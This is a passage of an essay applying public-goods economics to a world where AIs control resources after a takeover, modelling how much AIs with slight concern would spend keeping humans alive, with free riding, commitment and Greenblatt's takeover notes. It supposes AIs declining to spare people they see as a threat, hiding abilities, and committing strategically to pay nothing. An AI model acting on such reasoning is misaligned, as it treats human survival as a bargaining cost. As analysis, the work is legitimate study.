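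Here the AI with 50 units would spend 0.05 if it acted alone. The next-largest AI contributes nothing once others spend about 0.0056, and the largest already spends nine times that. The nine smaller AIs therefore contribute nothing, and the largest provides the whole 0.05. Humans get five times what ten equal AIs would have provided, even though half of the resources belong to AIs that contribute nothing.

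A rival would have to be much larger than 5.56 units before it contributed anything. Every AI that contributes stops when it has 999 units left for each unit of protection. Protection is the same for all of them, so all contributors keep the same amount for their own ends. Here that amount is 999 × 0.05, or 49.95 units, which is exactly what the contributor has left. A rival with less than 49.95 units already has fewer than 999 units for each unit of protection, so from its point of view humans are getting too much. It would withdraw some of the other AI's contribution and keep it if it could, but since it can't, the best it can do is contribute nothing.

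The cut-off is therefore 49.95 units. An AI with 49.9 units contributes nothing, even though it has 99.8% of the contributor's resources and cares exactly as much about humans. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) proves the general version: when preferences are identical, all contributors have the same private consumption, and anyone whose income is below a certain minimum gives nothing. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007), written for the anniversary of the 1986 paper, lists equal consumption among givers as one of the model's surprises.

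The result looks odd because the largest AI contributes while a rival in nearly the same position does not. The largest AI gives up only a thousandth of its resources, so a rival must start within a thousandth of it to have more than it has left. If both had α at 0.5, the largest AI would spend 25 of its 50 units, and any rival with more than 25 would contribute. The cut-off for a rival is always 1 − α times the resources of the largest AI, so it would be 45 at α = 0.1 and is 49.95 at α = 0.001. At a billionth, it would be so close to 50 that only an exact equal would contribute. The weaker the concern, the smaller the difference in resources needed for the largest AI to be the only contributor.

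Within that last thousandth, the rival's contribution rises quickly. It is zero when the rival has 49.95 units of resources, about 0.005 at 49.96, and 0.025, or half of the total, at 50. Humans would hardly notice, because total protection rises only from 0.05 to 0.050025 over the same range.

| How the AIs divide 100 units | Who pays | Total spent on humans |
|---|---|---|
| One AI holds 100 | That AI | 0.1 |
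| Two AIs hold 50 each | Both, 0.025 each | 0.050025 |
| One AI holds 50, nine share the rest | The largest | 0.05 |
| Ten AIs hold 10 each | All ten, 0.001 each | 0.01001 |
| A hundred AIs hold 1 each | All hundred, 0.00001 each | 0.001001 |

In every row, the total is within about a tenth of one percent of what the largest AI would spend if it were alone. When all the AIs have the same slight concern, the total can't fall below that amount, because the largest AI would make up the difference. It also can't rise much above it, because an AI contributes only if it has at least 999 units left for each unit of protection, and no AI has more units than the largest. So when concern is equal, what humans get depends almost entirely on the size of the largest AI, and very little on the number of other AIs or their resources. Spreading power evenly among AIs may have other advantages, but in this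 model it reduces what humans get.

### Why silence does not show indifference

Suppose that one of the nine small AIs gave 0.02 anyway, perhaps because it had promised to or had misjudged the others. The payer would respond by cutting its own contribution from 0.05 to

0.05 − 0.999 × 0.02 = 0.03002

The small AI would have given up 0.02 to raise the total for humans from 0.05 to 0.05002, a gain of a thousandth of what it gave up. The other 0.01998 would have gone to the main contributor to use as it liked. If the small AI disliked the main contributor's other goals, it would have done better to keep its resources.

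Economists call this crowding out. The small AI's decision to give nothing is therefore very weak evidence of what it wants. As long as the largest AI is contributing, an AI with α at 0.001 gives nothing, as does an AI that doesn't care about humans and even one that cares somewhat more than the largest AI does.

Suppose the AI with 50 units lost its concern for humans. If the other nine still cared, they would begin to contribute, spending about 0.0056 between them, and protection would fall by almost 90%. If they had been indifferent all along, it would fall to zero. While the largest AI was protecting humans, spending would be the same in both cases, so humans could not tell from the spending alone whether the other nine would contribute if it stopped.

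### Andreoni on large populations

Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that as the number of possible givers in the model grows, the fraction who contribute shrinks towards zero. Faias and colleagues summarise his result more bluntly, saying that in a large enough population only the richest gives.

The reasoning, as the textbook chapter *Altruism, Free Riding, and Crowding Out of Private Charity* sets it out, uses the cut-off again. Let w* be the resources at which an AI is just indifferent between giving and not giving. Every AI above w* spends exactly what it holds above w*, and every AI below spends nothing. The total from all these excesses must also be the amount of protection that leaves an AI with w* indifferent. In the model here, that means

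the sum of (w − w*) over all AIs above w* = αw*/(1 − α)

Adding more AIs at every level of wealth increases the sum on the left, because more AIs are above the cut-off. The two sides balance again only if w* rises, which leaves fewer AIs above it and a smaller excess for each. As the population grows, w* approaches the resources of the richest AI.

For example, suppose AIs have resources of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units, with equal numbers at each level. The table shows how many contribute if each would spend half its resources when acting alone, and how many if each would spend a thousandth.

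| AIs in total | Contributors if α = 0.5 | Contributors if α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, one at each level | 4, with 7 to 10 units each | 1, with 10 units |
| 20, two at each level | 6, with 8 to 10 units each | 2, with 10 units each |
| 100, ten at each level | 10, with 10 units each | 10, with 10 units each |

When the AIs' concern is strong, it takes a hundred of them before only the richest contribute. When their concern is slight, this happens with ten AIs, or even with two if one is more than 0.1% richer than the other. Andreoni's limit therefore describes a tiny group whose members barely care as well as it describes a vast population of moderately generous people.

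Andreoni thought this showed that the model was wrong about charity, because real giving looks nothing like what it predicts. *Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung 2024) lists the facts he pointed to. More than 85% of American households gave to charity. In 1971, the average household gave over $200, and even the poorest quarter averaged $70. When the government spent another dollar on charitable activities, private giving fell by only 5 to 28 cents, while the model predicts a fall of nearly a dollar.

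The usual fix is to assume that people get some satisfaction, called warm glow, from giving, beyond the good their gift does. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, write that any model that fits the evidence will probably need this assumption, and that without it the theory leads to "many absurd conclusions".

The model has predicted people's contributions poorly, but it would predict AIs' contributions better if they cared only about the outcome. However, an AI that picked up kindness from human writing might also have picked up the human wish to be the rescuer. If many AIs had this kind of warm glow, more of them would contribute, and the largest AI's contribution would displace less of the others'. Nobody knows which kind of concern AIs would have, if they had any.

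Chung explains the same facts differently. People care about different causes, so somebody who gives to wildlife can't free ride on donors to journalism. In his example with two citizens and two public goods, each citizen contributes only to the cause they care about more, and total contributions are as high as a planner would want. Free riding returns if many citizens share each cause. Among AIs, different priorities might reduce free riding over the details of how people live, with one AI contributing to preserve languages and another to preserve forests. They would help much less with bare survival, which every AI that cares about humans at all would want first.

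### What the model takes for granted

The figures so far assume that every AI needs the same resources to provide a unit of protection. One AI might need only half as much, perhaps because it already ran the places where people lived. If that AI had 30 units of resources, it would spend 0.03 to provide 0.06 units of protection. An AI with 50 units stops contributing once protection reaches about 0.05, so it would contribute nothing. Who contributes then depends on each AI's resources divided by the amount it needs per unit of protection, and the richest AI might not rank first. Cornes and Hartley extend their method to cases where that amount differs between AIs.

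The model also assumes that contributions add up, so that one AI's spending can replace another's. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes cases where the result depends on total effort from "weakest link" cases, where it depends on whoever does least. If each AI controlled a different region and any one could poison the air for everybody, the largest AI's spending could not make up for another's carelessness.

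The formula also uses a logarithm for convenience. This makes a complete lack of protection infinitely bad for an AI with even slight concern, so at least one AI always contributes something. Real AIs might ignore a preference that small, which was one of Greenblatt's worries. The logarithm also makes an AI's stand-alone amount grow in proportion to its resources. If its concern were worth a fixed amount instead, the results would be different.

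Each AI must also know roughly what the others will spend. Suppose that two AIs hold 50 units each and each expects the other to spend the full 0.05. Each then spends 0.00005, and humans get 0.0001, about a five-hundredth of the equilibrium total. Each AI cuts its spending almost one for one with what it expects the others to spend, so a mistake about the others changes the total by almost as much. Barbieri and Malueg studied a version of the model with private information and found that crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

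All of the AIs choose at the same time, but the outcome could change if the largest could choose first and make its choice final. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley 1996) describes such a leader, which works out how the follower will respond to each possible gift and picks the result it likes best. Suppose that the leader has 50 units and the follower 20. If the leader gives nothing, the follower gives its stand-alone amount of 0.02. The leader would have preferred 0.05, but it has saved 0.05 units, which at α = 0.001 are worth slightly more to it than the lost protection. So it gives nothing, and humans get 0.02 instead of 0.05. This works for the leader as long as the follower has more than about 18.4 units, a little over a third of what the leader has. Against nine AIs with 5.56 units each, the leader would still contribute, since they would provide too little without it.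 The leader must also be unable to add to the total later, because otherwise the follower would expect it to do so and would give nothing.

Finally, the model assumes that the AIs make no agreements. Ten equal AIs would all gain from a deal in which each contributed 0.01 and humans got 0.1, but each would be tempted to break it. An AI that kept its 0.01 while the others contributed would lose only a tenth of the protection and, by its own values, gain almost the full 0.01. The deal would therefore need something like Olson's selective incentives. Faias and colleagues describe one such scheme, which Varian worked out for two contributors. Each subsidises the other's giving, both end up better off, and with well-chosen subsidies they reach an efficient total. Equal AIs that could write and enforce such contracts would have little reason to provide only a tenth of what they could provide together.

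## The neutrality result: when moving resources between AIs changes nothing

The best-known theorem about this model is that the total spent on humans does not change when resources move from one contributor to another and the same AIs go on contributing. Economists call this neutrality. In the examples so far, the total depended heavily on how the AIs divided their resources. The two results are compatible because a contributor can lose resources without affecting the total only up to the amount it already contributes, and AIs with slight concern contribute very little.

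### What Warr proved

Peter Warr, who was interested in countries whose tax systems are too weak to pay for public goods, showed in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (1983) that moving income between people who already give to a public good does not change the total they give. Economists had assumed it would, because some people give away more of each extra dollar than others. Three years later, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalised the theorem and showed that a large enough transfer does change the total, because it changes who contributes.

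The theorem applies to AIs when resources move only among AIs that contribute in equilibrium, no resources are lost in the transfer, and no contributor loses more than it was contributing. In the new equilibrium, each contributor has changed its contribution by exactly what it gained or lost. Total protection is therefore the same as before, and every AI keeps the same amount for its own ends.

The proof starts from a fact about contributors. The amount x that a contributor keeps for its own ends depends only on total protection, G. With the logarithmic preferences of the previous section, x = G × (1 − α)/α. Other preferences give other formulas, and each AI can have its own, but x always rises with G if a richer AI would want more of both. Write the amount as f(G). A contributor's resources w are what it contributes plus what it keeps:

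w = g + f(G)

Adding up these equations for all the contributors turns their separate contributions into the total:

combined resources of the contributors = G + the sum of every contributor's f(G)

The right-hand side rises with G, so only one value of G satisfies the equation. No AI's individual resources appear in the equation. A transfer among contributors doesn't change their combined resources, so it doesn't change G or f(G).

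If one AI has 60 units, another has 50, and both have α = 0.5, each keeps as much as humans get in total, G. So 110 = 3G, and G is 36.67. An α of 0.5 is far more concern than any AI is likely to have, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The first AI contributes 23.33 and the second 13.33. If 5 units move from the first to the second, both have 55 and contribute 18.33, and the total is still 36.67. If the 5 units go the other way, the contributions become 28.33 and 8.33, with the same total.

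Warr's result holds even when the AIs don't care equally. If the second AI has α = 0.4 instead, the total is 31.43, of which the first AI contributes 28.57 and the second 2.86. After a transfer of 5 units from the first to the second, the contributions are 23.57 and 7.86, which still add up to 31.43. If each AI were acting alone, the same transfer would reduce spending on humans by half a unit, because the first would spend half of any extra unit on humans and the second only 40%.

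Suppose that the AI that lost 5 units contributes 5 less, and the AI that gained 5 contributes 5 more. In *Inequality, Market Imperfections, and the Voluntary Provision of Collective Goods*, Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov (2002) retell Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's explanation of why neither AI would then want to do anything else. The loser has fewer options than before, but its old outcome is still among them, so it has no reason to choose another. The gainer has some new options, in which it keeps more for itself and humans get less than the other AI alone used to provide. But it could already have moved in that direction before the transfer by contributing less, and it chose not to. When people played this game in a laboratory, according to *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, transfers left the total contribution unchanged, although individuals adjusted by less than the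 theory predicts.

The same reasoning limits what a common fund could do. Suppose the AIs with 60 and 50 units set up a fund that takes 10 from the first and 5 from the second and spends all 15 on humans. They would cut their own contributions to 13.33 and 8.33, and humans would still get 36.67. The fund changes what humans get only if it takes more from an AI than that AI was already contributing. When concern is slight, a small levy is enough. Ten equal AIs with 10 units each and α = 0.001 contribute about 0.001 each, so a levy of 0.001 on each would change nothing, but a levy of 0.01 on each would give humans about ten times as much.

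### The stronger contributor keeps no more than the weaker

In the example with equal concern, both AIs keep 36.67 units for their own ends, although one started with 10 more. The stronger AI gives all 10 of its extra units to humans. Contributors with equal concern always keep equal amounts, so, as Cornes and Hartley point out, they do equally well by their own values, whatever they started with.

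A contributor therefore gains as much when another contributor gets richer as when it does itself. If either AI found 3 more units, G would rise to 37.67 and each AI would keep 37.67. Neither has any reason to take resources from the other, as long as both would go on contributing afterwards. When the AIs' concern differs, the one that cares less keeps more. In the example with α at 0.5 and 0.4, the second AI started with 10 units fewer but keeps 47.14, while the first keeps 31.43.

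When AIs care only slightly, their contributions still equalise what they keep, but this hardly matters because it happens only when their resources are already nearly equal. Two AIs with 50.02 and 49.98 units and α = 0.001 contribute 0.045 and 0.005, and each keeps 49.975. If they have 60 and 40 units, the first keeps 59.94 and the second keeps all 40. A strong AI that cares only slightly gets nearly the full benefit of its strength, so it has as much reason as any other AI to want more strength.

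### How close to equal the AIs must be

Two AIs with the same α both contribute only if each holds more than (1 − α)/(2 − α) of their combined resources. At α = 0.5 that share is a third, so moving resources between them has no effect as long as neither holds more than two thirds. At α = 0.001 the share is 49.975%, so the theorem applies only while each AI holds between 49.975% and 50.025% of the total. Outside that range, protection is α times the richer AI's resources. The table shows what humans get when two AIs divide 100 units.

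| Division of 100 units | Total if α = 0.5 | Total if α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 33.33 | 0.050 |
| 60 and 40 | 33.33 | 0.060 |
| 70 and 30 | 35 | 0.070 |
| 90 and 10 | 45 | 0.090 |
| 100 and 0 | 50 | 0.100 |

The width of the range is α/(2 − α), or about half of α when α is small. If α were a billionth, neutrality would hold only over a range of about half a billionth of the combined resources. An agreement to hold equal shares might keep the AIs that closely matched for a while, but any difference in growth would soon end the match.

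With more AIs, the transfers that leave the total unchanged are even smaller. If ten equal AIs have 10 units each and α is 0.001, each contributes about 0.001 units and stops contributing once it loses that much. If one unit moves from one AI to another, the richer AI has 11 units and becomes the only contributor, and the total contribution rises from 0.010 to 0.011.

Another kind of neutrality applies much more widely. Faias and colleagues prove that moving resources among the AIs that contribute nothing also leaves total protection unchanged, as long as none of them becomes rich enough to start contributing. Those AIs still become richer or poorer, so only total protection stays the same. When one AI has 50 units and nine others share the remaining 50, almost any reshuffling among the nine leaves total protection unchanged, because none of them would contribute until it had more than 49.95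 units. It wouldn't matter to humans whether the nine were equal or one of them held most of the 50 units they share, but a transfer to or from the largest AI would affect humans.

### Who gains when one AI holds more

Andreoni and Kanbur's list of the model's surprises, drawn up for its anniversary, includes the result that making incomes more equal can reduce a public good. In the table, humans get twice as much from one slightly concerned AI with all the resources as from two such AIs with equal shares. Concentrating resources helps humans only if the resources go to an AI that cares about them. If one AI had 90 units and no concern for humans, and the other had 10 units and α = 0.001, humans would get 0.01, a fifth of what they would get if both AIs had 50 units and α = 0.001.

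Inequality can also benefit the contributors as a group. *In praise of inequality* (de Meza, Itaya and Myles, 1997) proved that a society can do better overall if it is unequal enough that only the rich provide the public good. Ley explains how in his diagrams of the private provision model. At the point where the weaker of two AIs with the same preferences stops contributing, the two are equally well off. If a small amount then moves from the weaker to the stronger, the weaker's direct loss equals the stronger's gain. But the stronger spends some of it on the public good, which also benefits the weaker, so the total gain is positive.

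AIs with slight concern for humans gain almost nothing from concentrating resources, because the stronger AI would spend only a thousandth of what it received on humans. If two AIs hold 100 units between them, their combined welfare, measured as the sum of their scores on the logarithmic formula, is highest with a split of 75 and 25 when α is 0.5, and 50.05 and 49.95 when α is 0.001. That sum doesn't include humans, whose protection would keep rising until one AI held everything.

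Dasgupta found in *Why Praise Inequality?* that even the modest case for inequality can fail when the public good is impure, meaning that the contributor gets some benefit from its own contribution that others don't. *Should Income Inequality be Praised?* (2016) reports that with several public goods, a transfer that makes incomes more equal may also raise welfare.

AIs that contribute nothing could even gain by giving some of their resources to the one that does. Cornes and Sandler (2000), in *Pareto-Improving Redistribution and Pure Public Goods*, found that such a transfer is more likely to benefit everybody when there are many non-contributors, when they value the good highly, and when extra income strongly increases what contributors give.

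Suppose that α is 0.5 for every AI, that one AI has 50 units, and that three others have 20 each. The first contributes 25 units to protection and the others contribute nothing. If each of the three gives the contributor 1 unit, the contributor has 53 units and protection rises by 6%, to 26.5. Each of the three gives up 5% of its own spending, which is a worthwhile trade for 6% more protection at α = 0.5. The contributor also benefits, because it keeps 26.5 units instead of 25. None of the three would give 1 unit alone, because the gift benefits the giver only if the other two give as well.

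Cornes and Hartley derive the exact condition under which non-contributors gain by giving resources to a single contributor. The product of three numbers must be greater than one: how many non-contributors there are, how much of its own spending each would give up for one more unit of protection, and the share of an extra unit of resources that the contributor would spend on protection. With logarithmic preferences and equal concern, the non-contributors must together hold more than (1 − α)/α times what the contributor holds. At α = 0.5, they must hold more than it does, and at α = 0.001, more than 999 times as much. Since each has less than the contributor, the second case requires at least a thousand of them. The contributor would also keep 999 of every 1,000 units they gave it for other uses, so AIs that wanted humans to get more would do better with an arrangement that paid only for protection,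 such as the mutual subsidies that Varian proposed.

### What breaks the result

The theorem assumes that each AI cares about the total and not about its own contribution. Bernheim (1986) argued that this assumption had untenable implications for people. In 1989 and 1990, Andreoni developed a version in which givers also enjoy a warm glow from their own gifts. Faias and colleagues report his main finding about transfers, that they raise the total if and only if the recipient cares more purely about the outcome than the one who loses resources. As long as the total stays the same, someone who cares only about the outcome changes their gift by the full amount of any gain or loss, while someone who cares only about their own gift changes it by only part of that amount. A transfer from the second kind of giver to the first therefore raises the first's gift by more than it lowers the second's.

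Suppose that AIs cared only about their own contributions and each gave a thousandth of its resources whatever the others did. Two AIs with 100 units between them would then spend 0.1 on humans however the units were divided. Transfers would still affect what each AI kept, since an AI that lost 10 units would keep 9.99 fewer. If the AIs instead put a weight of 0.0005 on the outcome and 0.0005 on their own contribution, humans would get about 0.075 when the AIs had equal resources and 0.0765 when they had 60 and 40 units. If they cared only about the outcome, humans would get 0.050 and 0.060. So although the neutrality theorem fails when AIs have warm glow, slightly concerned AIs with warm glow would come closer to neutrality over most divisions of resources than those without it.

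Neutrality also fails if some AIs need fewer resources than others to protect humans. In the earlier example of AIs with 60 and 50 units and α = 0.5, total protection is 40.83 if the second AI needs only 0.8 units of resources to provide a unit of protection. Moving 5 units from the first AI to the second raises total protection to 41.25. Cornes and Hartley show that a transfer like this benefits both AIs, including the one that gives up resources. The first AI keeps 41.25 units for itself instead of 40.83, despite starting with 5 fewer, because it can cut its contribution by more than it lost.

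The more efficient provider does worse than the first AI in this equilibrium, keeping 32.67 units before the transfer while the first AI keeps 40.83. An AI might therefore prefer not to become good at protecting humans, or might hide that ability.

Neutrality can also fail when contributors don't know each other's resources. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, study contributors who know their own resources but only the odds on everyone else's. They find that taxing everybody in proportion to income and returning the money in equal shares can raise or lower the total even if the same people contribute, because it makes each person's income less variable. Suppose that two AIs rank outcomes by multiplying protection by their own spending, which gives the same ranking as α = 0.5 when nothing is uncertain. If both are certain to have 55 units,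 humans get 36.67. If each instead has an equal chance of having 10 or 100 units, an AI with 10 contributes nothing and an AI with 100 contributes 40. Removing the uncertainty would therefore reduce the expected total from 40 to 36.67.

Uncertainty about AIs' concern for humanity may matter more than uncertainty about their resources, since hardware and energy are easier to observe than what an AI wants. Barbieri and Malueg cite examples by Gradstein, Nitzan and Slutsky in which neutrality easily fails when contributors don't know how much the others are willing to pay.

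Warr's proof covers only one public good, but Cornes and Itaya later found that neutrality can hold for several if their contributors overlap. For example, one AI might pay only for shelters, another only for forests, and a third for both. If resources move from the first to the second, the first spends less on shelters and the second spends more on forests. The third then shifts some of its spending from forests to shelters, and the totals stay the same. Without the third AI, people would get fewer shelters and more forests.

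The simple model also holds prices fixed. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality depends on contributors ignoring how their contributions affect the relative prices of private goods, and that neutrality can fail even when all contributors are identical. An AI with half the world's resources would presumably notice its effect on prices, though spending a thousandth of its resources on humans would not change prices much.

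Transfers among the AIs that contribute nothing could affect prices much more. Villanacci and Zenginobuz, whose work Faias and colleagues review, show that such transfers change what the givers and recipients buy, and so how much contributors can buy. Suppose 10 units move from an AI that wants computing hardware to one that wants to build in space, making the materials for shelters 10% more expensive. The largest AI, with 50 units and α = 0.001, would still spend 0.05 units on humans, but that would buy about 9% less protection.

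## Whether power or concern decides who pays

When all AIs care equally about humans, the largest one protects them, and its size determines how much protection they get. But AIs might care to very different degrees, especially if different companies built them for different work. In the model of the last two sections, the AI with the largest stand-alone amount then provides the protection. That amount is its concern multiplied by its resources.

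### Concern times resources

Suppose A has 90 units of resources and α = 0.001, so it would spend 0.09 on humans if no other AI spent anything. B has 10 units and α = 0.005. B cares five times as much as A, but it would spend only 0.05 alone. Since A provides 0.09, B contributes nothing. If B's α is 0.02 instead, it would spend 0.2 alone. B then provides all of it and A provides nothing, even though A has nine times the resources.

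A pays alone exactly when its stand-alone amount is at least as large as B's drop-out level, αw/(1 − α):

A's α × A's w ≥ (B's α × B's w) / (1 − B's α)

With more than two AIs, A has to pass this test against each of the others. When concern is slight, 1 − α is almost exactly 1, so the test comes down to which AI has the larger product of concern and resources.

Here, A alone contributes if B's α is below about 0.00892, and B alone contributes if B's α is above about 0.00901. Between those values, both contribute. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990) gives a formula for the total in that case, which I used for the third row of the table.

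| B's α | A contributes | B contributes | Total spent on humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.005 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.0901 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An AI with a tenth of another's resources will pay in its place if it cares slightly more than ten times as much about humanity. Whether power or concern decides who pays depends on which varies more between AIs. Ryan Greenblatt's notes on AI takeover discuss motives as weak as a trillionth of an AI's resources and as strong as a thousandth or more, a range of at least a billion to one. If AIs differed that much, a lead of ten or even a thousand to one in resources would often matter less than a difference in concern. If their concern were nearly the same, even a small lead in resources would decide who pays.

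A small AI could also provide everything humans need to survive if it cared enough. Suppose survival takes a billionth of everything the AIs own, and one AI owns a millionth. If that AI were willing to use a tenth of its resources on humans, it could provide a hundred times what they need.

But moving resources to an AI that cares more does not always help humans. Suppose that A and B divide 100 units, with α at 0.001 for A and 0.005 for B. If A has everything, humans get 0.1. As units move to B, A contributes less and B still contributes nothing, so the total falls to about 0.083 when B has 16.7 units. B then takes over as the contributor, and the total rises, returning to 0.1 when B has 20 units and reaching 0.5 when B has everything. Varian shows that, in general, when one of two agents contributes and the other free rides, moving a little wealth to the free rider lowers the total, while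 moving more can raise it by turning the free rider into a contributor.

### If concern doesn't grow with resources

All of these figures assume proportional concern, so that an AI with twice the resources would spend twice as much on humans. Concern could also be worth a fixed amount however rich the AI became. To see what that would change, suppose that an AI prefers outcomes with a higher value of

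x + a ln G

where x is still what it keeps for its own ends and G is total protection. One more unit of protection adds a/G to this value and costs one unit of x, so the AI gains from spending more until G equals a. If a is 2, it would spend 2 units alone, whether it owned 10 units or ten million. Its resources matter only if it has too few to pay.

In equilibrium, only the AI with the highest a spends anything on humans. If A has 90 units and a = 1, while B has 10 units and a = 2, B spends 2 units on humans and A spends none. Giving A a million more units would not change what either spends. If both had a = 2, they would still spend 2 units in total, and any split between them would be an equilibrium.

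The difference between the two kinds of concern comes from how an AI values what it keeps. With proportional concern, each doubling of x is worth the same to the AI, so the next unit matters less to it as it gets richer. With fixed concern, the next unit of x is always worth as much as the last. There are also cases in between. Suppose that the AI prefers outcomes with a higher value of

a ln G + x^(1−β) / (1−β)

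with β between 0 and 1. The AI then spends until G = a × x^β. At β = 0 this is fixed concern, and as β approaches 1 it becomes proportional concern. At β = 0.5, what an AI would spend alone grows roughly with the square root of its resources. A's ninefold advantage over B then counts only about threefold, and B would take over the payment if it cared a little more than three times as much as A. The lower β is, the less an AI's size counts.

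### Slight caring or a slight preference

Readers of Greenblatt's notes debated a similar question in the comments. One argued that an AI that cares slightly about something won't necessarily give it a slight share of resources. Suppose preserving the Earth means giving up one galaxy out of a billion that the AIs could reach. That galaxy still has about a hundred billion stars that an AI could use for something it wanted more. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents eats only peaches, unless they like variety, rather than devoting 1% of the pantry to apples. The reader thought Greenblatt had the default backwards, because small motives have no effect unless the AI has some other trait that makes them matter, such as a taste for variety or diminishing returns on everything else it wants.

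Another reader tried to estimate the absolute amount of computing given up to support one person. Assuming a person needs about a hundred times their own weight in matter to live in minimal comfort, the reader roughly calculated that the same matter could do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers could do in three billion years.

Greenblatt replied that he hadn't assumed diminishing returns or a taste for variety. By slight caring he meant a willingness to give up something like a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources in the decisions one actually faces. He called the peach-and-apple case a slight preference and agreed that the vast value of a galaxy could outweigh it. He also agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans alive, since it would have no reason to favour whoever was using the matter first. But he thought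 people often aren't like that, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get another galaxy.

A third reader objected that this gave a superintelligence the human habit of ignoring scale, which would badly damage its other abilities. Greenblatt answered that AIs' preferences might plausibly not be linear in resources, and that he didn't think the opposite was obvious. He distinguished proportional concern, which keeps its share of the AI's resources even when the AI learns that it is extremely rich, from fixed concern, which receives an absolute amount and so a smaller share as wealth grows.

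Two other possibilities came up in the thread. An AI might set aside a tiny share of its resources for each of a vast number of things it liked, and the share for humans might be too small to make up for the galaxies lost while it waited for them. Or it might choose the best use for each block of its resources separately, and find every time that using the block for humans was close to the best option but not the best.

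Greenblatt's definition answers the objection, but it makes his claim harder to support. If caring slightly means being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, he needs evidence that AIs' liking for people would take this proportional form, as well as evidence that they would like people at all. Paul Christiano's observation that people spend more than a trillionth of their resources on all sorts of things is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person can only use so many houses or dinners. An AI whose goals could use any amount of matter would not run out of uses in the same way. Greenblatt's galaxy example is better evidence for his side, since a utilitarian could use the whole prize and would still refuse it. The form of an AI's concern seems to me about as uncertain as whether it would have any.

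An AI might also see a risk in leaving people alive, and would count that risk along with the resources it gave up for them. An AI willing to give up at most a thousandth of its resources for human survival would refuse to spare people if it thought there was more than about a one in a thousand chance that they would take everything from it. If it would give up only a billionth, it would have to be almost certain that they couldn't. People might have computers outside its control or know how to build a rival AI, and prisoners sometimes escape with far fewer tools.

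### Who can commit first

In the earlier example, the leader and follower had equal concern, and the leader could avoid paying by moving first. Varian studied the case where the two care to different degrees, starting with fixed concern.

Suppose again that A has a = 1 and B has a = 2. If they choose at the same time, B pays 2. If B can choose first and make its choice final, its best options are to pay 2, which it values at 2 ln 2 − 2, or about −0.61, and to pay nothing, in which case A pays 1 and B's value is 2 ln 1 = 0. So B pays nothing, and humans get 1 instead of 2. If A goes first, it also pays nothing, but B then pays 2, as it would have done anyway, so humans lose only when the AI that cares more can commit first.

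Even if B went first, it would still contribute if A's a were below 1/e, or about 37%, of B's, according to Varian's formula. If A's a were 0.7, for example, B would contribute the full 2.

The same thing can happen with proportional concern. Suppose A has 90 units and α = 0.001, and B has 10 units and α = 0.005. If they choose at the same time, A contributes 0.09 units. If A commits first to giving nothing, B contributes 0.05. A loses some protection but saves 0.09 units, and is better off by its own values. If B's α were 0.003, its stand-alone amount would be a third of A's, and A would contribute even if it chose first. Varian proves that when two contributors would each want more of everything if they were richer, choosing one after the other never produces more of the public good than choosing at the same time, and can produce less.

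Moving first is always at least as good as moving second, so the AIs might compete for the chance. Here the AI that cares less would give up more for it. If A has a = 1 and B has a = 2, A would give up as much as 1.69 units to go first, and B only 0.61. Going first would save A from contributing 1 unit and raise protection from 1 unit to 2, while it would save B from contributing 2 units but cut protection from 2 units to 1. If the AIs could trade the right to move first, A would get it and humans would get the full 2 units. A race decided by speed or strength would not tend to favour the AI that cares less.

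Going first works only if the other AI believes the choice is final. A person can rarely prove that, but an AI might, by sending its resources far away or by making itself unable to change its code and then letting the other AI inspect that code.

B might also be unsure whether A cares at all. Suppose B has a = 2, goes first, and thinks there is a probability p that A cares as much as B does and otherwise doesn't care at all. Each unit B provides makes a difference only if A is indifferent, because a caring A would bring the total up to 2 anyway. B therefore gives 2 × (1 − p) units, which is 1.4 if p is 0.3 and only 0.2 if p is 0.9. In the second case, there is a 10% chance that A is indifferent and humans get a tenth of what B would have provided alone.

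The AI that cares more can also shift part of the bill by subsidising the other. Suppose that B promises, before they both choose, to refund slightly over half of whatever A spends. Protection now costs A about half as much, so A wants the total to be slightly over 2, and B no longer needs to spend anything directly. Each ends up paying about 1. A would prefer no offer, since without it A had 2 units of protection for nothing. Varian shows that if A can also subsidise B, the only equilibrium is the efficient one, in which the total is 3 and each pays in proportion to how much it cares, so A pays 1 and B pays 2. Humans get half as much protection again, but A is still about 0.59 units worse off than when it paid nothing, while B is about 0.81 better off. B could compensate A for taking part out of its gain, and would probably have to.

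Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, tested the model with 192 students in Nottingham. The students played in changing pairs, where one player got more out of a shared account than the other. When the two players' returns were fairly similar, the pairs contributed 14.3 tokens on average if both chose at once, and 10.2 if the player with the higher return went first. The model predicted 15 and 6. When the returns were far apart, the order made little difference to the total, as the model predicted.

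But the students did not divide the cost as predicted. In the similar pairs, higher-return players who went first should have given nothing, but they gave 7.7 tokens on average. One reason is that second movers often refused to make up for a partner who gave little, even when they would have earned more by doing so. About 60% of the second movers' contributions that were lower than their own interest called for came after the first mover had given two tokens or fewer, and such contributions became more common with experience. Going first brought the higher-return player no advantage. *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010) reports a later experiment in which people who could choose when to contribute avoided the order in which the person who valued the good most committed early to a low amount.

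An AI that cared only about what happened to humans would not punish a free rider by letting humans have less, because that would hurt the people it wanted to protect. An AI that had picked up human resentment of free riders might do so. If other AIs expected this, they would be less tempted to commit to giving nothing, but if they didn't expect it, humans would end up with less.

### Whether AIs care together or separately

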